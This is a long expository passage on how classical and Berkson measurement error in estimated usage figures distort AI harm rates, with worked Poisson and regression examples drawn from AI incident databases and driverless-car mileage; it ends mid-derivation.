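# Berkson and classical measurement error in AI harm rates with estimated usage denominators

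## Harm rates and the usage figures beneath them

An AI harm rate is the number of harmful events involving an AI system, divided by the amount of use in which those events could have happened. Examples include injury crashes per million driverless miles and dangerous chatbot answers per thousand conversations about suicide. Public-health agencies have long used such rates because the number of cases of a disease is hard to interpret without the size of the population. For AI products, the numerator usually comes from press reports, lawsuits or a regulator's files. The denominator is harder to get because companies rarely publish how much people use their systems in situations where the harm could occur. Analysts therefore use a proxy, such as a round number of weekly users from a company announcement. An error in that figure makes the rate wrong even if the harms were counted carefully.

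### What a count of incidents mixes together

The best-known figures on AI harm are plain counts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on media reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that detects incidents in international news, using the method described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor's count reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

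The number of reported incidents rose 55 percent, from 233 to 362. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. Only the last of these is danger in the ordinary sense, so the rise alone does not show that the systems became more dangerous.

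Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot for a year, the chatbot harms 40 of every million users, and a quarter of those harms reach a database. The database gains 100 entries that year and 200 the next. The chatbot may now harm 80 of every million users, or it may have 20 million users who are each as safe as before. Or journalists may have become more interested, so that half of the harms now reach the database. Santoro (2026) uses a doubling of this kind in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* to introduce what he calls the denominator problem. He argues that without a figure for use, nobody can tell these explanations apart, although each would call for a different policy.

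The number of users and the danger per user can also change in opposite directions. If the number of users triples and the danger per user halves, the count of harms rises by half even though the product has become safer. Mengesha and colleagues estimate roughly this pattern for chatbots and self-harm, with more harm in total but less per conversation.

A count of harms can rise quickly just because use grows. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to an earlier version of its safety page. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million. At the average rate Waymo now reports, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the running total of such crashes would rise from about 114 to about 182 in six months with no change in how well the cars drive.

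The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to have received more media attention recently but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share partly adjusts for press interest, but it is not a harm rate, because the number of articles about AI doesn't indicate how much people use it, such as how many asked a chatbot for medical advice.

### Notation, and a model of chance

The harm count, $Y$, is the number of harmful events in some period. The exposure, $X$, is the true amount of use that could have led to the harm, measured in users, hours, messages or miles. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", so someone who asks a chatbot only for recipes adds one to its user count but almost nothing to its exposure for self-harm. The harm rate, $\lambda$, is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. If we had a perfect record of both $Y$ and $X$, the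 natural estimate of $\lambda$ would be $Y/X$.

Analysts seldom have $X$, so they use reported usage, $W$, a published or estimated figure that can differ greatly from it. For example, nobody records how much people use deepfake software. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore used a proxy, the stars that users of the code-hosting site GitHub had given to eight popular repositories, with each star's weight halving every 24 months. They acknowledge that this proxy tracks the availability of tools, so their deepfake results describe reporting relative to availability rather than risk per use.

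Even with $X$ in hand, $Y/X$ would not land exactly on $\lambda$ every year, because harmful events are partly a matter of luck. The standard way to describe the luck is the Poisson model. Cut the exposure into tiny pieces, say single miles. Suppose every mile carries the same very small chance of a crash, and a crash on one mile does not alter the chance on the next. The number of crashes then follows a Poisson distribution, whose average is

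$$E(Y) = \lambda X.$$

At a fixed harm rate, doubling the miles driven doubles the expected number of crashes. Similarly, a rate of 2 events per million hours and an exposure of 5 million hours a year give an expected count of 10 events a year. If the actual count follows a Poisson distribution, it will be exactly 10 in only about one year out of eight, but between 4 and 17 in more than 95 years out of 100. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the typical scatter is the square root of the expected count. That is about 3 events when the expected count is 10 and 100 events when it is 10,000, or about 32 percent and 1 percent of the expected count.

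In practice analysts usually work with logarithms,

$$\log E(Y) = \log \lambda + \log X,$$

and call $\log X$ the offset. They fix its coefficient at one, which forces the model to describe events per unit of exposure. Anything else they add, such as a time trend or the release of a new version, then acts on $\lambda$.

The assumption that events arrive independently can fail badly. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 driverless-car incidents that had produced 565 press reports. When they organised the data by report date, the variance was more than 12 times the mean, as one would expect when a single crash leads to dozens of articles. The variance fell to 1.2 times the mean when they counted incidents by the month they happened, and the Poisson model then fitted about as well as the negative binomial, which allows extra scatter. Both models can include the same offset, which requires a value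 for $X$.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

Before anyone can measure $X$, someone has to choose its unit. Hospitals are the hard case for Santoro, who describes three candidates.

The finest unit of AI use is the model output, which includes every risk score, diagnostic prediction or treatment flag that a system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs. A coarser unit is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds to it. Most electronic health records do not mark these decisions today, though better logging could fix that. The coarsest unit is the patient encounter in which any AI system was active, whether it affected the central judgment or did something trivial in the background. Hospitals could approximate the number of these encounters most easily from data they already hold.

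Take an invented hospital in which 12 patients come to harm in a year.

| Unit of exposure | Amount in the year | Harmful events | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 600,000 | 12 | 0.02 per 1,000 |
| AI-assisted decision | 6,000 | 12 | 2 per 1,000 |
| Patient encounter | 2,000 | 12 | 6 per 1,000 |

The largest rate is 300 times the smallest, though both describe the same 12 patients, so a vendor who could choose the denominator would have a reason to choose the one that gives the lowest rate. Changes in a rate over time can be just as misleading. If a software update recalculates every patient's score twice as often, the number of outputs doubles and the rate per output halves, even though 12 patients are still harmed.

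Santoro says that each unit implies a different view of who is responsible, but does not choose between them. If exposure means the opportunity for harm, the decision seems to be the best unit, since a score that nobody reads and no machine acts on can hardly injure a patient. Even a perfect count of decisions would not establish what caused the harm. Some of the 12 patients might also have been harmed under unassisted care, and only a comparison with such care could show how many.

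### Driverless cars, the best-measured case

According to Santoro, driverless cars are the one field where the denominator problem largely does not exist, because regulators can see both the numerator (crashes) and the denominator (miles). That made driverless cars a natural place to test how much can be learned from an incident database without such data, as Abraham and colleagues did in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

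They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic surveillance. Each month goes into one of six phases, running from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", according to how high the incident level is and whether it is rising. They did this once with the AI Incident Database and once with the collision reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires from companies testing driverless cars. Over 85 months the two classifications agreed in 13, or 15.3 percent. Two unrelated classifications with the same mix of phases would agree 9.7 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa puts such a result on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

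$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062.$$

Part of this disagreement was inevitable. In 46 of the 85 months, the two sources could not have matched, because the database had no incidents and the classification of the DMV's reports put no month in the empty phase. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched, compared with about eight expected by chance. That agreement is slightly better than the kappa suggests, but still too weak for a regulator to act on. Slow reporting does not explain the disagreement either. Abraham and colleagues shifted the two series against each other by up to six months and found no significant correlation at any lag.

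The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV's record then dropped to near zero, while incidents in the press-based database rose slightly over the following months because coverage had jumped.

Both series in that comparison are counts, unadjusted for exposure, so the kappa of 0.062 is evidence about reporting. When Abraham and colleagues do account for exposure, they divide 39 incidents by 23.4 million miles and get 1.67 incidents per million miles for December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly rate drifts downward, which they take as a sign that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, explains the incident counts. However, the drift is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.274). The denominator is also weaker than it looks, because the incidents come from several states and the miles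 only from California, a mismatch that the paper acknowledges.

The California miles are also incomplete. Until April 2026, companies had to report mileage only for vehicles on testing permits, not for commercial service under deployment permits, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports 4,498,066 test miles in the year to November 2024, down from over 9 million the year before. Anyone who read $W$ as $X$ would have concluded that driverless driving in California had halved. Some of that drop may be real, since Cruise had left the road. But the California State Assembly paper puts Waymo alone at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, far more than all companies' test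 miles over about the same period. The new rules also require companies to report mileage from commercial service.

NHTSA publishes national crash counts for automated vehicles without adjusting for exposure, because its federal reporting rule, the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, does not require companies to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. In April 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked the agency to require monthly mileage. Its comment also shows how much the choice of records to count in $Y$ matters. In its study of the federal records, IIHS (2026) discarded 25 percent because they involved no crash, no public road or a car under manual control. It then set aside 78 percent of the rest as milder than anything human drivers typically report to the police, which left about one record in six.

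So even here Santoro's optimism holds mainly where a company chooses to publish its own mileage. Waymo does, and it calculates 95 percent confidence intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method. These intervals account for random variation in $Y$ but treat $X$ as known, which is reasonable for a fleet that logs its miles. Someone could apply the same formula to a chatbot, using a user count from a press release instead of miles. For the same number of harmful events, the interval would be just as narrow relative to the rate, even though the rate could be wrong by a factor of two or ten.

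For most AI products, then, we can compute only $Y/W$. The reported figure $W$ may have classical error, where it scatters around the true exposure, or Berkson error, where the true exposure scatters around it. The reported figure may also err in one direction, as California's test miles did. If the harms are counted correctly, what happens to $\lambda$ when $W$ is not $X$?

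## Two kinds of random error in a usage figure

Classical and Berkson error look the same in a single figure. If a company reports 100 million weekly users for a chatbot that has 110 million, the gap is 10 million under either kind. The two differ in how the gaps across many products correlate with the reported and true figures.

In classical error, reported usage equals true exposure plus noise,

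$$W = X + U,$$

where the error $U$ averages zero and is independent of $X$. A product with 200 million real users is as likely to get too high a figure as a product with 50 million. If someone could measure the same product again and again, the results would scatter around its true number.

In Berkson error, true exposure equals reported usage plus noise,

$$X = W + U,$$

where $U$ averages zero at every value of $W$. Take all the products with a reported figure of 100 million. Some have more users than that and some have fewer, but their true average is 100 million.

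Moving $U$ to the other side and changing its sign turns one equation into the other, so only the condition on $U$ distinguishes the two kinds of error. If $U$ is independent of $X$ and $W = X + U$, the covariance of $U$ with $W$ equals the variance of $U$, which is positive unless there is no error. The error in a noisy figure therefore can't be independent of both the true value $X$ and the reported value $W$.

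Suppose many AI products have the same harm rate $\lambda$ of 10 events per million users a week. Their true exposure averages 100 million weekly users, with a standard deviation of 50 million, so a product of average size causes about 1,000 harmful events a week. The error in the usage figures has a standard deviation of 25 million.

### Berkson's controlled experiment

Statisticians mostly took the classical model for granted until Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, published *Are There Two Regressions?* in 1950. (Berkson's paradox, a distortion from studying only selected cases such as hospital patients, is a separate idea.) The paper contrasts two ways of getting data. If a researcher samples from an existing population and measures the explanatory variable, errors in that variable bias the fitted line. If the researcher instead runs an experiment and chooses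 the variable's values, which Berkson called a controlled observation, errors in those values do not bias the line, even though the calculation ignores those errors.

The title refers to a related difference. In sampled data, the best line for predicting $y$ from $x$ differs from the best line for predicting $x$ from $y$, so there are two regressions. Berkson argued that there is only one in a controlled experiment, whichever variable the experimenter controls.

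According to Freedman in *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology*, Berkson's own example was the volume of a preparation pipetted into a test tube. The worker aims for 10 millilitres, writes down 10, and delivers slightly more or less each time. Similarly, a cook sets an oven to 200 degrees and the true temperature varies around that setting. In both cases the recorded value is set before the error occurs, so it carries no information about the error. *Ratios* (2007) points out that, at a fixed setting, the true value and the error of the recorded value are perfectly negatively correlated. For each degree hotter the oven is, the dial reads one degree lower relative to the true temperature.

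Few AI usage figures are settings in this sense, but the planned size of a staged release comes close. Suppose a company plans to switch on a feature for 5 million accounts, and technical problems make the actual number somewhat higher or lower. An analyst who uses the planned 5 million as $W$ has Berkson error, as long as the problems do not systematically raise or lower the number.

### Classical error flattens the slope

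A product's expected harms are $\lambda X$. If we plot harms against true exposure for many equally dangerous products, the points therefore lie around a straight line through the origin, and the slope of that line is the harm rate. With only $W$ to hand, an analyst would fit the line to reported usage instead. (Dividing each product's harms by its own reported usage is a different calculation, and the same errors affect it differently.)

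The least-squares slope is the covariance of harms and reported usage divided by the variance of reported usage. Write the harms as $Y = \lambda X + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance scatter from the Poisson model, and suppose that the error in the usage figure has nothing to do with that scatter. Under classical error the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y, W) = \mathrm{Cov}(\lambda X + \varepsilon,\; X + U) = \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(X),$$

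because $U$ is unrelated to everything in $Y$. The variance does pick up the noise, since $\mathrm{Var}(W) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(U)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{slope} = \lambda\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(U)}.$$

Carroll and Ruppert (2002) give this derivation in their course notes and call the fraction $\rho$ the reliability ratio or attenuation factor. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, so classical error always pulls the slope towards zero, an effect called attenuation.

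In the running example, working in millions of users,

$$\rho = \frac{50^2}{50^2 + 25^2} = \frac{2{,}500}{3{,}125} = 0.8,$$

and the slope is 8 events per million users instead of 10. A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, here 100 million users and 1,000 events. Its intercept is therefore $1{,}000 - 8 \times 100 = 200$. Taken literally, the line predicts 200 harmful events a week from a product that nobody uses.

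A product can have a reported figure of 200 million users because it has that many, or because it has fewer and the error was positive. Products with true exposure near 100 million are much more common than products near 200 million, so the true figure is often lower than the reported one. If exposure and error both follow normal distributions, products reported at 200 million average 180 million users and cause about 1,800 events a week rather than 2,000. Products reported at 50 million average 60 million and cause 600 events. A line through those two points has a slope of 8 weekly events per million reported users, below the true rate of 10 per million.

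Collecting data on more products narrows the confidence interval around the slope but does not remove the bias. Arslan (2026), in *Berkson Error*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 3,000 observations each, with a true slope of 0.8 and a reliability of about two thirds. The fitted slopes averaged 0.54, and none of the 1,000 confidence intervals contained the true value.

The loss can be large in real data too. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (Muff, Riebler and colleagues, 2013) examines how inbreeding affects growth in 26 populations of Alpine ibex, where the inbreeding coefficient is itself estimated from genetic samples. Allowing for classical error roughly doubled the estimated slope, from −0.91 to −1.84, but both intervals included zero, so the data don't settle the true effect.

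Reliability depends on how much the true values differ, as well as on the measuring method. If an analyst keeps only products of similar size, so that the standard deviation of true exposure drops from 50 million to 25 million while the error stays the same, reliability falls to 0.5 and the slope to 5. Carroll and Ruppert show this effect with one food questionnaire used on two groups, nurses in the Boston area and a national American sample. The variance of the differences between measurements, which reflects error, was nearly identical at 47 and 45. The variance of the sums, which also reflects real variation in diet, was 152 among the nurses and 296 in the national sample. Carroll and Ruppert advise against borrowing a reliability figure from another study.

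Attenuation leaves a slope of zero unchanged, so in a simple regression like this one, classical error can hide a link between usage and harm but can't create one.

That reassurance no longer holds when the analyst compares groups. For example, consumer chatbots might average 150 million users and coding assistants 50 million, with a standard deviation of 50 million within each group and 10 events per million users in both. If the analyst fits a common slope and a separate starting level for each group, the slope is again 8. The chatbots' level is $1{,}500 - 8 \times 150 = 300$ events and the coding assistants' level is $500 - 8 \times 50 = 100$. Chatbots appear to cause 200 more harmful events a week than their usage explains, although the two groups are equally dangerous, because the flattened slope undercorrects for their higher usage.

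### Berkson error leaves the slope alone

Now suppose the truth scatters around the report, $X = W + U$. The covariance becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y, W) = \mathrm{Cov}(\lambda W + \lambda U + \varepsilon,\; W) = \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(W),$$

because $U$ is unrelated to $W$. Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(W)$ leaves exactly $\lambda$. The slope in the running example is 10 events per million users and the intercept is zero, as they would be with perfect data. Products reported at 200 million really do average 200 million users, so their harms average 2,000 a week.

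The argument assumes only that true usage averages $W$ among products reported at $W$, so the errors can differ in size between products. This matters for AI because products have anywhere from thousands of users to more than a billion, and an error is more naturally a percentage than a fixed number of users. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* gives a multiplicative version, $X = WU$, where $U$ averages one at every reported value. True usage still averages $W$, and the slope is still $\lambda$.

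Berkson error makes the estimated slope less precise. With perfect usage figures, weekly harms in the example would scatter around the line by about 32 events, which is the random variation in a Poisson count averaging 1,000. Berkson error raises the scatter to about 252 events, because products with the same reported figure have different numbers of users. Classical error raises it to about 226. For a sample of 100 products, a typical 95 percent interval for the slope would run from about 8.9 to 11.1 under Berkson error and from about 7.2 to 8.8 under classical error. The classical interval is narrower but excludes the true slope of 10.

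Muff and colleagues also give a real example of Berkson error. Ecologists grew rainforest seedlings in 15 shadehouses, aiming for one of three light levels in each. The light that reached the plants differed from house to house, so the three targets stood in for 15 true values. Allowing for the Berkson error made no visible difference to the estimated effect of light on growth, though the intervals became slightly wider.

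The derivation assumes that expected harm rises in a straight line with usage. Suppose instead that some harm grew with the square of usage, perhaps because users pass it on to one another. Products reported at 100 million users would then have an average squared usage of $100^2 + 25^2 = 10{,}625$ rather than 10,000, and the analyst would predict about 6 percent too few events. *Regressions with Berkson errors in covariates* (Schennach, 2013) develops a method for curved relationships because Berkson error can distort them. The problem does not occur for harms that arise separately from each unit of use, as in the Poisson model, because their expected number is proportional to usage.

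### The spread of the reported figures

The two errors also have opposite effects on how much products appear to differ. Under classical error, the noise adds to the real differences, so $\mathrm{Var}(W) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(U)$ and the reported figures are more spread out than the true ones. Under Berkson error, $\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}(W) + \mathrm{Var}(U)$, so the reported figures are less spread out. In both cases in the table, the standard deviation is 50 million for the true figures and 25 million for the error. The distributions are assumed to be normal, which gives about 2 percent of products an impossible negative number of users but has little effect on the arithmetic.

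| | Classical error | Berkson error |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | $W = X + U$ | $X = W + U$ |
| Error is unrelated to | the truth, $X$ | the report, $W$ |
| Standard deviation of reported usage | 55.9 million | 43.3 million |
| Slope of harms on reported usage | 8 per million | 10 per million |
| Intercept | 200 events | 0 events |
| Average truth when the report is 200 million | 180 million | 200 million |
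| Average report when the truth is 200 million | 200 million | 175 million |
| Share of products reported above 200 million | 3.7% | 1.0% |

The true share of products above 200 million is 2.3 percent. A regulator counting these products from the reported figures would find too many with classical error and fewer than half of them with Berkson error. Berkson error is harmless to the slope of a straight line, but an analyst who reads the extremes directly off the reported figures will get them wrong. Freedman makes this point against the common belief that Berkson error is harmless.

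Under Berkson error, reports can be biased measurements of true usage, as the average reports in the table show. Among products with 200 million true users, the reports average only 175 million. Schennach notes that this shift rules out correction methods that assume the report is centred on the truth.

### Telling the two apart

Random error in a usage figure is classical if it is independent of the product's true exposure, and Berkson if it is independent of the reported figure. Independent here means that knowing that quantity wouldn't help us guess whether the reported figure is too high or too low.

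Experts disagree about how easy it is to tell classical error from Berkson error. Wu, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, consider it relatively easy in practice. By their rule, an estimate made separately for each individual, particularly one that could be repeated, has classical error, and a single value given to a whole group has Berkson error. Carroll and Ruppert use much the same rule but warn that the two can be hard to distinguish and that sometimes neither model holds exactly. AI usage figures seem closer to the hard cases, because the type of error depends on how the figure was produced, and publishers often leave that out.

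A firm that runs a web-traffic panel records the browsing of a sample of people and scales the results up to the population. If 1,000 of 100,000 panel members visited a chatbot, the chance selection of members makes the estimate wrong by about 3 percent. This sampling error is classical because a second panel would give a slightly different estimate around the same true value. The percentage error is larger for a small product, about 10 percent if only 100 members visited, while the absolute error is larger for a big one. Strictly speaking, the error is therefore not independent of true exposure, but it still averages zero at every true value, which is enough to produce attenuation.

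The same panel can instead yield a figure with Berkson error if the firm processes the data further before publication. Suppose the firm knows the real user numbers for some products, fits a regression that predicts them from panel visits, and publishes the predictions for similar products. Regression predictions have Berkson error because the residuals of a well-fitted regression are unrelated to its predictions. Freedman's example is Schofield's equation, which estimates a person's resting energy use from age, sex and weight. Arslan reran the simulation with such predictions in place of noisy measurements. The slopes averaged 0.802, against a true 0.8, and 96 percent of the intervals contained the true value.

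A survey can also produce either kind of error. When a pollster asks 2,000 adults whether they used a chatbot last week and multiplies the share by the population, the sampling error is classical, as with the panel. The type of error is less clear when people report their hours of use. Someone who counts yesterday's hours and multiplies by seven gives a noisy measurement of their usual week, because yesterday may have been unusual. Someone who thinks the answer lies between two and six hours may say four. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, analysed answers of the second sort, where respondents give the best prediction they can from what they know. The error in such an answer is uncorrelated with the answer and correlated with the truth, so it does not bias the slope. This requires respondents to predict their own behaviour well, and people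 who are embarrassed by their usage, or who have no idea of it, presumably do not.

The standard case of Berkson error is a group average assigned to each member. Occupational researchers give every worker in a job category the same exposure, and air-pollution researchers give everyone in a district the reading for the district. Likewise, an analyst might enter 20 million users for each of 25 image generators that have 500 million between them. The true numbers scatter around 20 million and average exactly that. A group average depends on all the members, unlike the ideal meter with classical error described in *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*, whose reading for one person does not depend on anyone else in the study. Since all 25 products have the same $W$, the analyst can't estimate a slope from them alone and has to compare them with other groups.

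*Measurement error in time-series analysis* states that area averages produce pure Berkson error only if the averages themselves contain no error. If the 500 million was really 400 million, all 25 figures are too high by the same amount, and the gaps no longer average zero.

Rounding is the least obvious of the four cases. A product reported at 200 million users after rounding to the nearest 100 million has between 150 and 250 million. The rounding error is Berkson error if product sizes are spread evenly. For example, if true exposures are spread evenly from 50 to 350 million, the true exposures in each band average exactly the rounded figure, and the slope stays at 10.

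In the running example, however, product sizes cluster around 100 million, so the products that round to 200 million lie mostly in the lower half of the band and average about 176 million. Across all the bands, the slope is about 7.6 events per million users, slightly worse than the classical case in the table. The rounded figures are also more spread out than the true ones, with a standard deviation of 57 million. Schneeweiss, Komlos and Ahmad, in *Symmetric and Asymmetric Rounding*, find that regressions on rounded data are typically biased. The rounding error is not independent of the true figure either, because the true figure determines it completely, so 170 million always rounds up by 30 million. Neither definition fits, but assuming classical error here would be roughly right, while assuming Berkson error would be a serious mistake.

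Many real figures contain both kinds of error. *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health*, a simulation study, treats the error in exposure to fine particles as 43 percent classical and 57 percent Berkson. A usage figure could contain both if an analyst estimated category averages from a noisy panel and then assigned each product the average for its category. Only the classical part flattens the slope. If the error variance in the running example is split equally between the two kinds, the reported figures have the same standard deviation as the true ones, 50 million, but the slope is 8.75. So even an analyst who knew the true spread and found that the reported spread matched it could not rule out a flattened slope.

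### Turning a classical model around with Bayes' theorem

A classical model describes the reports we would expect from a product with a given true exposure. Analysts usually have the opposite problem, since they know the report and want the truth. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

$$f(x \mid w) = \frac{f(w \mid x)\, f(x)}{\int f(w \mid x')\, f(x')\, dx'}.$$

Here $f(w \mid x)$ is the classical error model, $f(x)$ describes how common products of each true size are, and the integral rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Peterson, Nethery and colleagues (2023) explain the conversion in an appendix to *A Bayesian Spatial Berkson error approach to estimate small area opioid mortality*, their study of opioid deaths in Georgia's 159 counties, where the denominators are uncertain population estimates.

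Take a product reported at 200 million. The error model favours true values near 200 million, while the distribution of product sizes favours values near 100 million. With normal distributions the result is a weighted average, in which the report gets the reliability as its weight:

$$0.8 \times 200 + 0.2 \times 100 = 180.$$

The truth is therefore centred on 180 million, with a standard deviation of about 22 million. For any reported value, the general form is

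$$X = 20 + 0.8\,W + U^{*}, \qquad U^{*} = 0.2\,(X - 100) - 0.8\,U.$$

The new error $U^{*}$ is uncorrelated with $W$. Its first part has a covariance with $W$ of $0.2 \times 2{,}500 = 500$ and its second part has a covariance of $-0.8 \times 625 = -500$, so the two sum to zero.

The error here is classical, but Peterson and colleagues point out that the equation has the form of a Berkson model, with the truth on the left and an unrelated error on the right. It differs from Berkson error in the slope of $X$ on $W$. Berkson error requires the truth to average 200 million when the report is 200 million, and here it averages 180 million. Applying Bayes' theorem has not changed the reported figures, which still have a standard deviation of 55.9 million and are still correlated with the original error $U$. A line fitted to them still has a slope of 8.

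The new figure $20 + 0.8W$ does have Berkson error. An analyst who replaces each report with this value gets the slope of 10 back. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) explains that this is the idea behind calibration. However, the numbers 20 and 0.8 come from the true distribution of product sizes, so the analyst has to know that distribution first.

The conversion also shows when the distinction stops mattering. If all sizes were equally common, $f(x)$ would be constant, and the truth would be centred on the report even under classical error. This is nearly the case whenever the true sizes vary much more than the error. With a true standard deviation of 500 million instead of 50 million, the reliability in the example would be 0.998. This may help Peterson and colleagues, who model the true population as scattered around the published estimate. Some of their estimates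 come from the American Community Survey, whose sampling error ought to be classical by the independence test. Counties differ in population by far more than the survey's usual error, so the mismatch probably has little effect on their results outside the smallest counties.

AI products also differ enormously in size, but this does less to limit the effect of errors in the usage figures if those errors grow with the products. An error of a factor of two is proportionally the same for a product with a billion users as for one with a million.

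## What each kind of error does to a harm rate

People who publish a harm rate usually just divide harmful events by reported usage. Unlike the line fitted through many products in the previous section, this calculation has no slope to flatten, so classical and Berkson error affect it in other ways.

### Why a denominator is not an ordinary explanatory variable

An ordinary Poisson regression estimates a coefficient for each explanatory variable, and classical error in a variable biases its coefficient. *The naïve estimator of a Poisson regression model with measurement errors* (Wada and Kurosawa, 2022) derives the bias for variables that need not follow a normal distribution. In one case, the variable and its error both follow gamma distributions, which are skewed and allow only positive values. With a reliability of 0.8, the formula for this case gives a coefficient about 20 percent too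 small when the effect is weak, and less than 20 percent too small when the effect is strong and positive.

The coefficient of the offset in a rate model stays at one even when $\log W$ replaces $\log X$, since nobody estimates it. The error therefore ends up in the rate itself:

$$\frac{Y}{W} = \frac{Y}{X} \times \frac{X}{W}.$$

The first factor is the estimate we would get from perfect usage data. The second is the coverage ratio, $R = X/W$, which is true exposure divided by reported usage. A chatbot with 110 million users and a reported figure of 100 million has a coverage ratio of 1.1, so its apparent harm rate is 10 percent too high. Among all products with the same reported figure, the apparent rate averages

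$$\lambda \, E(R \mid W).$$

Under Berkson error, $R$ averages one, so the apparent rate averages $\lambda$. Under classical error, the average of $R$ depends on $W$.

Peterson and colleagues found much research on errors in explanatory variables but almost none on errors in the population figures that serve as offsets. We therefore have to derive most of the effects from the definitions. The effects differ between four common uses of a harm rate: pooling many products, rating each product separately, comparing two products, and asking how harm grows with use.

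### Pooled rates

A pooled rate is total events divided by total reported usage. The errors in the running example average zero, so total reported usage is close to total true usage when there are many products. The pooled rate is then close to the true rate of 10 weekly events per million users under either kind of error.

Averaging the products' separate rates is less safe than pooling their events and users. Suppose two products each have 100 million users and 1,000 events, a true rate of 10 events per million users, but classical error makes the reported user counts 75 million and 125 million. The separate rates are then 13.3 and 8, which average 10.7, while the pooled rate is 2,000 events over 200 million users, or 10 per million. The average is too high because an underestimate of usage raises a rate by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. Now suppose the error is Berkson, so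 that both reported counts are 100 million and the true counts are 75 million and 125 million. At the same true rate, the products cause 750 and 1,250 events. Their calculated rates are 7.5 and 12.5, and both the average and the pooled rate are 10.

Pooling also makes the estimate more precise, as long as the errors are independent across products. Across 25 products of average size, the error in total usage is about 5 percent, compared with 25 percent for one product. The Poisson uncertainty in the 25,000 events from those products is only 0.6 percent, so an interval that treats usage as known would be about eight times too narrow.

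The way the analyst chose the products can also bias the pooled rate. Suppose the pool contains only products with reported figures above 200 million, perhaps because a regulator covers only those. Under classical error, their reported figures average about 222 million and their true figures about 198 million, so the pooled rate is 8.9 instead of 10, and adding more such products doesn't correct it. Under Berkson error, the pooled rate stays at 10 for any selection based on the reported figure.

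### Separate rates make large products look safer

The same thing happens when an analyst calculates a rate for each product. Every product here has a true rate of 10 events per million. Under classical error, products reported at 200 million cause about 1,800 events a week, so their apparent rate is 9 per million. Products reported at 50 million cause 600 events, so their apparent rate is 12 per million.

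| Reported users | Average true users, classical error | Apparent rate per million, classical error | Apparent rate per million, Berkson error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 40 million | 16 | 10 |
| 50 million | 60 million | 12 | 10 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 10 | 10 |
| 200 million | 180 million | 9 | 10 |
| 300 million | 260 million | 8.7 | 10 |

The average apparent rate under classical error is $8 + 200/W$, with $W$ in millions. The 8 and the 200 are the slope and intercept of the flattened line from the previous section. Dividing that line by $W$ makes large products look safer than small ones, because the false intercept adds less to their rates. If a regulator investigated every product above 11 events per million, products with reported usage below about 67 million would exceed the limit on average, even though they are no more dangerous than the rest.

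To protect privacy, the US Census Bureau deliberately adds random noise to its population counts, which introduces classical error when the counts are used as denominators. The Bureau released trial versions of the 2010 census with this noise added. In *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping*, Li, Coull and colleagues (2023) used three of these versions to calculate rates of death before age 65 in small areas of Massachusetts and Georgia, treating the originally published counts as the truth. Small and large counts get the same amount of noise, so the relative error is larger for small ones.

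In Massachusetts, the local death rates for Black residents had the largest errors because few Black residents live in most of the areas. The two earlier versions also underestimated the Black population on average, which raised those rates. The bureau processes the noisy counts further, for example to remove negative values, so the error in the final figures is not purely classical. In the latest version, which had much less noise, the errors in the local rates nearly disappeared. The statewide comparison hardly changed. Li and colleagues estimated that premature mortality was 16 or 17 percent higher among Black than among white residents, after allowing for poverty, whether they used the original counts or any of the three noisy versions.

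The broad comparison held despite the census noise, which is encouraging for AI harm rates, but that noise was small relative to a state's population. A 25 percent error in a major chatbot's user count wouldn't average out in the same way, because there are only a few major chatbots.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Berkson error leaves a product's apparent rate correct on average, but any one rate can be far off. Take a product with a reported figure of 100 million users, and let the true figure have a standard deviation of 20 million, slightly less than in the running example. The variance of its weekly harms is

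$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid W) = \lambda W + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(U) = 1{,}000 + 10^2 \times 20^2 = 41{,}000.$$

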